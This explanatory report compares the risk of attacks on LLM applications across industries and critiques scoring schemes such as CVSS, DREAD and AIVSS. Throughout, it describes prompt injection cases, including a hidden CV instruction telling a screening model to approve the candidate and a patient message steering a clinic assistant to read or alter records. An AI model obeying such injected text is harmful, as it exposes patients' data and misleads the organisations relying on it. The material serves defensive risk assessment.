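# Comparing the risk of attacks on large language models across industries: how to score exposure, attack difficulty and impact

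## What is being compared: attacks, exposure, difficulty and impact

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to produce text and, when connected to tools, can trigger actions. Shops use LLMs to answer customers, hospitals use them to draft notes, and software companies use them to write code. In each case, an attacker who controls some of the text the model receives may be able to change what the application does or get at the data it holds. The risk is presumably greater in some industries than in others, but nobody seems to have published a validated ranking, and researchers are still assembling the methods for making one.

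The natural unit for a ranking is the *deployment*, meaning one LLM application in use, with its model, data sources, tools, permissions and human checks.

### How an application builds its context

An LLM works on a *context*, a block of text that the application assembles each time it calls the model. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a typical arrangement. A conversation is a list of messages, each labelled with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs that the model has called. When the model calls a tool, such as a web search, the application runs it, appends the result to the list and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. Before each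 call, software converts the list into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

Many applications also search a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many attacks on deployed LLM applications to this practice and to the use of *agents*, applications that pass the model's output to tools and the tools' results back to the model. By the time an agent answers, its context may contain text from the developer, the user, the writer of a stored document and the owner of a web page.

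OpenAI intends the role labels to rank these authors. A developer's instruction overrides a user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

In a large language model, every token passes through the same attention mechanism (the part of the network through which tokens influence one another), with no built-in distinction between instructions and data (*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, 2026). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker by how the text sounds, not by its role label.

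An earlier experiment by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, shows the weakness in a harmless form. They gave models a task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and added an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. A model should answer the question if it is in the instructions but treat it as more text to judge if it is in the data, so the word "murder" should appear in the output only in the first case. The *separation score* is the share of cases where a model leaves the question in the data unanswered, counting only cases where it answers the same question in the instructions. On 9,160 such items, no model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made the model less useful. The models date from 2024, so the scores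 are out of date.

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles commands and data differently, and developers can enforce the difference with a standard technique. An LLM only predicts the next token, so developers have no equivalent distinction to enforce.

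Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this intuition into a theorem. Imagine an ideal detector that examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate the detector can reach is

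$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs one time in twenty. For raw tokens the overlap is plain, since instructions and data share words like "the" and "you". For the deeper layers, where a word's representation depends on its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their result also exempts systems that take the decision away from the model, for instance by having a separate program decide which tool calls may run. So the theorem, if its assumptions hold, rules out a guarantee from inside the model. It puts no figure on how often attacks succeed, and a comparison of industries needs that figure.

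### The attacks

*Prompt injection* means getting an LLM application to treat an attacker's text as instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text, and indirect if the attacker hides it in content that the application reads. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden instruction to their CV for the model to approve it, without accessing the recruiter's system.

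*Data extraction* means making an LLM application reveal training data, stored documents, user data or hidden instructions. A defence that protects one of these may not protect another. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that protecting a model against memorising its training data does not help if the document search ignores access rights. The harm also depends on what is revealed. Leaked hidden instructions do much more harm if they contain a password than if they contain only general guidance. Attackers often use prompt injection to extract data, so counting the two as separate attacks will count some events twice.

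*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to break its safety rules, for example to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Sources differ on how it relates to prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, and NIST classes it as a direct attack by the user. In *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, jailbreaking targets the model's core constraints, while prompt injection manipulates its output through crafted input. The useful distinction for comparing industries is whose interests suffer. Jailbreaking a shop's chatbot into writing something rude embarrasses the shop, while injecting instructions into its refund assistant may let an attacker steal its money.

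All of these are attacks *on* LLM applications. Criminals also carry out attacks *with* LLMs, using them to write phishing emails, spread misinformation or look for software flaws. Natanzi and Tang include such abuse in their survey but note that it need not involve any vulnerability in the model. A bank that has never deployed an LLM can still receive phishing emails written by one. The resulting losses don't measure the risk of deploying an LLM, so they belong in a different comparison. If an attacker uses an LLM to write injections against a bank's own assistant, the attack belongs in this comparison because it targets the bank's deployment.

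### Exposure, attack difficulty, impact and risk

*Exposure* is how many deployments an industry or activity has, and how far outsiders' text can reach them. A chatbot on a public website is clearly exposed. *AI Insights* warns that internal systems are vulnerable too. An assistant that only employees can open may still process emails from anybody.

*Attack difficulty* is how many attempts and how much time, skill, access and money an attacker needs to succeed against a stated deployment. Researchers usually report part of it as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or targets for which an attack meets a stated success criterion. The criterion matters because a table of success rates might list as "success" both a jailbreak that yields unsafe text and an agent that sends an unauthorised email, which Natanzi and Tang refuse to equate.

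*Impact* is the financial, safety, privacy, service or legal harm that follows a successful attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors (Schneier on Security, February 2026), divides an attack into seven steps, starting with injection, which gets the attacker's instructions into the model's context. Later steps include getting past the model's safety training, finding out which services it can reach, persisting in its memory and spreading to other systems. An attack can fail at any of these steps, so a test that covers only injection measures difficulty but not impact.

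*Risk* combines these quantities. Natanzi and Tang define it loosely, as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. For a single deployment over a year, a more exact version is

$$\text{risk} = \text{attempts} \times \text{attack success rate} \times \text{average harm per success}$$

With 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 1% and an average harm of \$5,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is \$10,000 a year. Exposure and attack difficulty both affect the number of attempts and the success rate, and they interact. Attackers tend to avoid the kinds of deployment they find difficult to attack, so greater difficulty reduces the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

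### Why a base model has no risk score of its own

None of these quantities belongs to a model by itself. Natanzi and Tang therefore score what they call a deployment scenario, which they write as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

$$\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{H})$$

The letters stand for the model, the pipeline that builds its context, the data sources it can reach, its tools, its authority and its human oversight. *Authority* is what a deployment may read, change, send or spend without human approval.

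Suppose a clinic uses one LLM in two ways. A bot on its website answers questions about opening hours, and an assistant in the back office reads patients' messages and updates their records.

| Part | Opening-hours bot | Patient-message assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose LLM | The same LLM |
| Context pipeline | Clinic's instructions, visitor's question, published timetable | Clinic's instructions, staff request, patient messages, passages from records, tool results |
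| Data | The timetable | Medical records and correspondence |
| Tools | None | Record search, record editing |
| Authority | May reply to the visitor | May read any record and change contact details |
| Human oversight | Nobody checks replies | A clinician approves changes to medication; a log keeps every edit |

Anyone on the internet can send the bot a message, but the reply goes back to the sender, and the bot has no confidential information to reveal. Indirect injection is possible only if someone can tamper with the timetable. The worst outcome is probably that someone shares a screenshot of an embarrassing reply.

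Fewer people can reach the assistant, but an attacker only needs to write to the clinic as a patient. The message enters the assistant's context when a member of staff asks for a summary. David C's rule of thumb is to judge impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Here, the attacker could read any patient's record and change any patient's contact details. If the attacker changed a telephone number, the clinic could ring the wrong person with a patient's test results. The clinician's approval protects the medication list only if the clinician checks each change before approving it.

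The clinic could also lower the risk without changing the model. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant could open only the sender's own record while the sender's message was in its context. An attacker would therefore gain much less, though the attack would be just as easy to start.

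Natanzi and Tang's own ratings follow the same pattern. They give a public chatbot without tools "medium" priority because many people can reach it but it has few effects outside the chat. An agent with access to email, calendar and browser gets "high" priority. In their view, the most urgent cases combine untrusted content, private data and external actions, and the clinic's assistant has all three. They also single out healthcare because its privacy requirements are strict and bad advice can have serious consequences. These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements of attacks, and Natanzi and Tang say users should adjust them to the case.

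To turn a scenario into a priority, Natanzi and Tang propose

$$R = f(E, F, I, D, O)$$

where E is exposure, F is feasibility for the attacker (the reverse of attack difficulty), I is impact, D is defence maturity and O is observability, meaning how well the organisation can reconstruct an attack afterwards. They describe what goes into each input but leave *f* open. This makes it a scheme and not yet a formula, unlike the published scoring systems of software security. Somebody still has to choose the scales, the weights and the way the inputs combine.

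Whether the ratings are added or multiplied can change which system ranks as riskier. Suppose an analyst rates the bot 5 for exposure, 5 for feasibility and 1 for impact, and rates the assistant 2, 3 and 5, with defences and observability equal. Adding the ratings gives the bot 11 and the assistant 10. Multiplying them gives the bot 25 and the assistant 30. Neither method is clearly right, because such ratings are *ordinal scores*, which give an order but not distances, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

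R can also count the same protection twice. If testers measure feasibility with the system's defences switched on, the result already reflects how much harder those defences make an attack, and a separate term for defence maturity counts them again. None of the five inputs measures how much anyone wants to attack the system, so two identical assistants, one at a village clinic and one at a hospital that treats politicians, would get the same R.

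### Three meanings of "most at risk"

The question "which industry is most at risk?" is ambiguous, even if every deployment is scored perfectly. It could refer to the risk of a typical deployment, the total risk across a typical organisation's deployments, or the total risk across the industry. In the invented figures below, a different industry has the highest risk on each measure.

| | Hospitals | Banks | Shops |
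|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 1,000 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Deployments in each | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Yearly risk per deployment | \$10,000 | \$4,000 | \$1,000 |
| Yearly risk per organisation | \$50,000 | \$400,000 | \$1,000 |
| Yearly risk in the industry | \$50 million | \$80 million | \$100 million |

Hospitals have the highest risk per deployment, banks the highest per organisation and shops the highest in total. A team deciding whether to launch an assistant wants the figure per deployment. An insurer pricing a policy for a whole company wants the figure per organisation, and a government deciding where to spend on protection may want the total.

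The figure per deployment also averages over very different kinds of system. If hospitals added thousands of chatbots that answer questions about opening hours, their average would drop sharply, but their existing assistants that edit records would be as dangerous as before. Comparing activities, such as answering public enquiries or editing records, avoids much of this problem, though official industry classifications sort businesses by what they produce, not by what their software is allowed to do.

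Many applications rely on a small number of base models, and NIST notes that a weakness in one of these models can affect a wide range of applications. Expected losses can still be added up as usual, but the losses may occur together. An attack that works against a popular model and a common way of deploying it could reach thousands of shops in the same week. An insurer or regulator concerned about the worst year rather than the average one also needs to know which models and suppliers an industry's deployments share.

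## Scoring formulas from software security, and how well they fit language models

Natanzi and Tang list the factors a risk score should take into account but don't say how to combine them. Software security has used formulas to do this for about twenty years, because a large organisation learns of more flaws in its software than it can fix at once and must decide which to fix first. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about each flaw, and a scoring scheme turns the answers into a score or a priority. Such a scheme would work for comparing industries only if its questions made sense for attacks on LLMs and a given score meant the same thing in a hospital as in a bank.

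### Four older schemes

| Scheme | Inputs about difficulty | Inputs about impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS v4.0 base score | Attack vector, attack complexity, attack requirements, privileges required, user interaction | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the attacked system and in systems beyond it | 0 to 10 |
| DREAD | Reproducibility, exploitability, discoverability | Damage, affected users | Average of the five ratings, up to 10 |
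| OWASP Risk Rating | Attackers' skill, motivation, opportunity and number; ease of discovery and exploitation; defenders' awareness and chance of detection | Confidentiality, integrity, availability; financial loss, reputation, legal breaches, privacy | Likelihood and impact, combined in a matrix |
| SSVC, version for software suppliers | Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate it | Value of what the attacker reaches, technical impact, public safety | One of four priorities |

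The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry standard. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published by FIRST, the US-based non-profit that maintains it, is the official specification of version 4.0. *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, lists the answers an assessor can give. The attack vector is how close the attacker has to get, from Network (anywhere on the internet) to Physical (touching the machine). Attack complexity is Low or High, and attack requirements (special conditions the attack depends on) are None or Present. The attacker may need no, low or high privileges, and the victim may have to do nothing, something passive or something active. Each of the six impacts is High, Low or None.

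Most of these questions apply to the clinic's patient-message assistant described earlier. The attack arrives over the network, the attacker needs no staff account, and an employee only has to ask for a summary as usual. The attack threatens confidentiality because the assistant can read any record, and integrity because the assistant can change contact details.

Attack complexity is harder to score. An assessor can choose between only two values, but an injection that works half the time is far more useful to an attacker than one that works once in a thousand attempts. Controlled tests can distinguish between these injections by measuring their success rates.

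According to FIRST, a base score combines the assessor's answers about the flaw itself with default values that give the highest severity for the threat and the environment. A purely theoretical attack can therefore have the same base score as one that criminals use every day. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a summary by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, mentions that many base scores were too high and that the designers revised the threat metrics partly to lower the full score. Rapid7 (2023), another security company, advises against using the base score alone to assess risk.

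The environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. They include requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) covers separately. A hospital could set a high confidentiality requirement for its patient records and a low one for its canteen menu. The guide also covers supplemental metrics such as Safety and Value Density, but these don't change the score.

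DREAD, which Microsoft developed, is simpler. The assessor averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five ratings concern difficulty, so an easy, nearly harmless attack can score as high as a difficult, disastrous one.

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) developed the OWASP Risk Rating for web applications. As Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) describe it in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, the assessor averages ratings of the attackers and of the flaw to get a likelihood, and averages ratings of technical and business damage to get an impact. A matrix then combines the two. For example, a likelihood of 5 out of 10 (Medium) and an impact of 6 (High) give an overall rating of High. Of the four schemes, this one is the most useful for comparing industries,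 because it rates financial loss, legal breaches and, unlike Natanzi and Tang's formula, attackers' motivation. But some of its ratings are easy to get backwards. Mansour Bahar and Wazan define skill level as the expertise an attack needs, from 1 (low) to 10 (high), and average it into the likelihood. Taken literally, this rates attacks that need more expertise as more likely.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. Software suppliers use one tree to decide how urgently to write a fix, and its possible results are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle and Immediate. Organisations that run the software use another, which considers the system's exposure and the impact on people. This second tree is better suited to comparing industries. Its results are priorities, so an analyst could count how many deployments in an industry need immediate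 action but couldn't add the priorities up into a total risk.

### AIVSS: scoring the agent as well as the flaw

OWASP has since drafted version 0.8 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a scheme for agents. It assumes that the same flaw does more harm in a more capable system. OWASP's example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

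The assessor scores the flaw with CVSS v4.0, then scores the agent on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The last two columns below show how one assessor might score the clinic's opening-hours bot and its patient-message assistant, assuming the bot treats every question separately and keeps full logs.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Bot | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
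| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
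| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0 | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or code | 0 | 0 |
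| Factor sum | | | | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The factor sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills. OWASP calls this uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

$$\text{AARS} = (10 - \text{CVSS base}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS base} + \text{AARS}) \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that an exploit works and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, arguing that prompt injections are often written in plain language, so an attacker can quickly reuse a demonstration. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

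Suppose both of the clinic's applications contain a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, a demonstrated exploit and partial defences. In practice the bot's CVSS score would probably be lower because it has no confidential data, but using the same score for both isolates the effect of the ten factors.

For the assistant, the uplift is 4.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.52, and (6.0 + 2.52) × 0.83 gives an AIVSS score of 7.1. For the bot, the uplift is 4.0 × 0.15 × 0.97 = 0.58, and (6.0 + 0.58) × 0.83 gives a score of 5.5. AIVSS uses the CVSS bands, in which scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 High, and from 9.0 Critical. The assistant is therefore High and the bot Medium, which is the order Natanzi and Tang's reasoning would give.

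A half-point disagreement over one factor could change the assistant's band. The assistant changes contact details without approval but needs a clinician's approval to change medication, so another assessor might reasonably give it 0.5 for autonomy. Its factor sum would then be 6.0 and its score 6.9, which would put it in the Medium band with the other application.

The mitigation factor can matter even more. With strong defences the assistant would score 5.7, and a flaw scoring 10 would drop to 6.7, so no flaw behind strong defences can be rated High. But the factor cannot go below 0.67, so no defence can cut a score by more than about a third. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten could therefore get the same factor as one that stops all but one in a million. OWASP set this minimum on the grounds that agents behave in ways no tested defence can fully cover. It calls the value, which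 the designers agreed among themselves, provisional and intends to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

Rapid7 notes that the attack complexity rating in CVSS v4.0 already accounts for mitigating controls, so defences can count twice, as they can in Natanzi and Tang's formula.

### What AIVSS scores can and cannot separate

AIVSS tends to push scores for capable agents towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked attack scenarios, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. This is partly because OWASP assumes weak defences in every scenario, and partly because the formula adds a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, which raises low scores the most. A trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1, in an agent scoring 1 on every factor, would get 9.7 before mitigation.

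This can still be useful to the agent's owner. In the scenario with a CVSS score of 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, and the agent's own features account for 5.0 of the final 7.1 points. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, for which developers have no complete fix.

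Experts who helped to write AIVSS rank the risks differently from its worked scenarios. In a December 2025 survey, contributors put access-control failures first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. The scenario for goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten, and the one for critical systems comes seventh. The survey therefore gives the formula little support, but the mismatch doesn't refute it, because each scenario is only one case of a broader risk.

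A bigger problem for comparing industries is that none of the ten factors measures how sensitive the data is or how many people an attack would affect. Two assistants with the same design would have the same factor sum even if one read bookings at a gym and the other read notes at a psychiatric clinic. The CVSS base score includes confidentiality, but a complete leak can count as High in both places. CVSS's environmental metrics can distinguish the two, but the AIVSS formula uses only the base score.

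OWASP's water-treatment scenario has the same limitation. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to an agent, which shuts off a city's water supply. The scenario scores 9.2, and none of the inputs would change if the city had five million inhabitants instead of five thousand. The inputs also leave out how many such agents an industry runs. AIVSS describes how much freedom an agent has, which is useful for comparing industries, but much of the difference between them is in whom the agent can harm.

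### Why averaging the scores goes wrong

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they are ordinal. This warning applies, for example, to comparing the average score of hospital deployments with that of bank deployments.

Averaging scores can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score of 3.0 corresponds to an expected yearly loss of \$1,000, 6.5 to \$20,000 and 9.5 to \$1 million. Hospitals have one deployment at 9.5 and one at 3.0, while banks have two at 6.5. The average score is 6.25 for hospitals and 6.5 for banks, so banks look slightly riskier, but the average expected yearly loss is about \$500,000 for hospitals and \$20,000 for banks.

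OWASP recommends reading scores by band and treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. An analyst can safely calculate the share of each industry's deployments in each band, which in the example would at least reveal the hospitals' Critical deployment. But a small difference in score can still change a deployment's band. OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful, and half a point moved the clinic's assistant across that boundary.

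The formula also does some of what the warning rules out, because adding up the ten factors assumes that half a point of autonomy matters as much as half a point of self-modification. OWASP offers no measurements to support this. Averaging damage with discoverability, as DREAD does, involves the same kind of assumption. Such scores can help a team sort its own list of problems, but they are weak evidence of how much two industries differ in risk.

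### A test of the older schemes on 56 attacks

In 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether the four older schemes can tell attacks on LLMs apart. They collected eight attacks for each of seven types: jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without it, prompt injection, evasion of classifiers, extraction of models or data, inference about training data, and poisoning of training data. They used CVSS version 3.1, which was still the most widely used version at the time.

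The researchers estimated that experts would need months or even years to score 56 attacks under four schemes by hand, so they used three LLM systems instead (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI). They averaged the three scores and checked the reasoning behind them. When GPT-4o gave one attack 8 for discoverability and the other two gave it 6, they found that GPT-4o had misunderstood the term. After they explained it, GPT-4o lowered its score to 5.

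To measure how well a scheme separates attacks, Mansour Bahar and Wazan used two statistics. For numerical ratings they took the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For ratings in categories they took entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks in category $i$. Entropy is 0 if every attack gets the same answer, and 1 if two answers split the attacks evenly.

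Their scores for the eight jailbreaks that use the model's internals show what these statistics measure. On DREAD, four of the attacks score 5 for discoverability and four score 6, which gives a coefficient of variation of 9%. Reproducibility scores range from 6 to 9, with a coefficient of about 18%. On CVSS, all eight have the same attack vector and the same three impact ratings, so the entropy of those ratings is zero. Attack complexity is High for five and Low for three, which gives an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum for a rating with two possible values.

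Mansour Bahar and Wazan report that the ratings varied little across the full set of attacks, though broader ratings separated the attacks better. They conclude that many of the ratings suit LLM attacks poorly, especially those with a fixed list of answers, as in CVSS, and they call for more flexible schemes designed for LLMs.

The scorers might be responsible for some of the uniformity. An LLM may give similar ratings to anything that reads like a jailbreak, whatever the scoring scheme. Averaging also hides disagreements. For the damage done by one attack, GPT-4o gave a 6, Llama a 5 and Perplexity an 8, and the final rating was 6. The reviewers may have added to the uniformity too. When GPT-4o answered that the jailbreaks affected confidentiality but not integrity, the reviewers pressed it with a leading question until it changed its answer, and all eight attacks ended up rated High for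 integrity. The scores also contain errors, since four of the eight attacks have identical CVSS answers but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan first tried their method on nine ordinary software flaws that already had official scores. The LLMs' CVSS answers matched the official ones on 66 of 68 items, so the LLMs can give different answers to different flaws. Their SSVC answers matched on only 27 of 36 items, and only one of the nine flaws matched completely. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw.

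This reply is weaker than it looks because the LLMs may have seen the nine flaws' CVSS scores in training. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, and their scores had been public for years, whereas the new attacks had no published scores. A better check would be for security experts to score a sample of the 56 attacks without seeing the LLMs' answers. If the experts' scores varied just as little, the low variation would probably not be due to using LLMs as scorers.

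Even then, low variation wouldn't prove that the schemes had failed. The eight jailbreaks may really be about equally dangerous, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no independent measure of danger to check the scores against.

The most plausible explanation may be that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored attacks without specifying where they took place. The damage a jailbreak does depends on the deployment. GPT-4o and Llama rated the damage moderate because the attack needed particular kinds of input, while Perplexity based its rating on settings where the harm would be serious. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also used SSVC's decision tree for suppliers, which leaves out the exposure of the deployed system. If they had scored each attack against the clinic's bot and then against its assistant, the impact ratings would probably have varied much more.

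### An assessment of one sector: education

In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) reviewed some 70 publications, listed 50 attacks on LLMs and the infrastructure around them, and used DREAD to rate the risk of each attack specifically in education.

Zahid and colleagues first sorted the attacks into three levels of complexity. A low-complexity attack takes a single step or little expertise. A medium-complexity attack takes several steps but no very specialised tools, and a high-complexity attack requires advanced methods or detailed knowledge of the system. They rated direct injection as low and indirect injection as medium. These ratings are judgements based on the literature, and the team didn't carry out the attacks to measure how long they took or how often they worked.

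For DREAD, they described what ratings of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 mean in education. For example, a damage rating of 7.5 covers disclosure of personal information, and 10 covers disruption of teaching, financial loss or disinformation. The table shows their four highest-scoring attacks and three others for comparison.

| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Score |
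|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Direct injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Token smuggling (disguising banned words) | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Multi-step jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Training data extraction | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Indirect injection | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Ransomware | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.0 |

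The four attacks that score 9.0 are the only ones rated critical. Another 32 are rated high, 14 medium and none low. The scores range only from 5.5 to 9.0, partly because of how the ratings are described. A rating of 2.5 for reproducibility or exploitability means the attack is extremely difficult or impossible, so an attack that somebody has shown to work will usually get at least 5.

The top four entries are less certain than the table suggests. Adversarial prompts and direct injection are arguably one attack, since both consist of typing instructions that the model should not follow. The multi-step jailbreak gets 10 for reproducibility, which the descriptions allow for an attack that takes a single step or needs no inside knowledge. But 7.5 fits this jailbreak better, because the descriptions assign it to an attack that takes several steps without inside knowledge. That change would lower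 the jailbreak's overall score to 8.5, and it would no longer be rated critical.

Ransomware shows how much DREAD favours easy attacks. It gets the maximum for damage and affected users, but only 7.0 overall. By the same descriptions, a one-step attack that anyone could carry out would also score 7.0, even if it exposed only one student's non-sensitive data. Zahid and colleagues note that criminals can hire ransomware as a service, which would raise its reproducibility to 10. They say this would take the score to 9.5 and make ransomware critical, but their formula gives 8.0, which still only rates as high.

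Security and education experts on the research team assigned all the ratings. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, that other experts would probably give different ones, and that the scores would change in a particular institution.

Zahid and colleagues suggest that others could apply their list of attacks to healthcare, finance or industrial automation. The list should transfer well enough, but the scores are harder to compare between industries. Typing an injection into a chatbot is about as easy at a bank as at a university if the two chatbots have the same design, so most of the difference in scores would have to come from the ratings for damage and affected users. Those are the two ratings that Zahid and colleagues described specifically for education. The top rating for affected users is "all stakeholders", which could mean 300 people at a school or millions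 at a bank. The damage scale has no level for physical injury, which a hospital would need.

Suppose a hospital's team rated indirect injection at 9.0, one point higher than the rating for education. The attack might be worse in hospitals, or the team might have described its damage scale differently or been stricter. To find out which, the same assessors would have to score named deployments in both industries, using one set of descriptions that covered injury as well as money and expressed affected users as a number. They would also need to publish the five ratings separately so readers could see whether a difference came from the difficulty of the attack or from its impact.

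## Surveys: choosing industries and measuring their use of language models

Scoring deployments in two industries requires a list of industries and a rough count of the deployments in each. Statistical agencies have good lists, but they count businesses that use AI rather than deployments an attacker could reach and misuse.

### Ways to divide the economy

For official statistics, North America classifies businesses by NAICS codes, the EU uses NACE, and the United Nations maintains a worldwide scheme, ISIC, which NACE follows at the top level. In NAICS, for example, code 52 is Finance and Insurance, and longer codes separate banks from insurers. A business normally has one main code, which prevents double counting.

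These codes can group very different organisations together. The US health care sector includes child care as well as hospitals. The healthcare consultancy Kent Applied analysed official data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

Governments also list *critical sectors*, whose disruption would do serious harm to the country. The US list has 16, including energy, dams and financial services. These lists help with thinking about impact, but their sectors don't match the statistical codes. The energy sector, for example, includes oil wells, power stations and pipelines, which are classified in NAICS under mining, utilities and transportation. An analyst who wants an adoption rate for "energy" has to combine parts of all three.

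A third option is to compare activities that cut across industries, such as hiring, customer service, coding and claims handling. This can work better, as hiring shows. In David C's example of prompt injection, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV. The table compares LLM screening of CVs at two employers with the patient-message assistant from the clinic example, which is set in a hospital here.

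| | CV screening at a bank | CV screening at a hospital | Patient messages at the same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | Job applicants | Job applicants | Patients |
| Private data in reach | Other applications | Other applications | Medical records |
| Authority | Ranks or rejects applicants | Ranks or rejects applicants | Changes contact details |
| What an attacker might want | An interview | An interview | Another patient's records |

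The two screening tools could even be the same product. Hiring somebody unqualified may do slightly more harm at a hospital than at a bank, but both employers would normally check qualifications before anyone started work. The hospital's two deployments have much less in common.

A usable list has units that don't overlap, has adoption data for each unit, and groups together deployments that read similar inputs and have similar authority. Statistical codes do well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, while the opposite is true of activities. Activities can overlap within a single deployment. For example, an insurer's assistant that answers a customer's question and then pays the claim is doing both customer service and claims handling. An analyst therefore needs a rule, such as filing each deployment under the activity that requires its most powerful permission.

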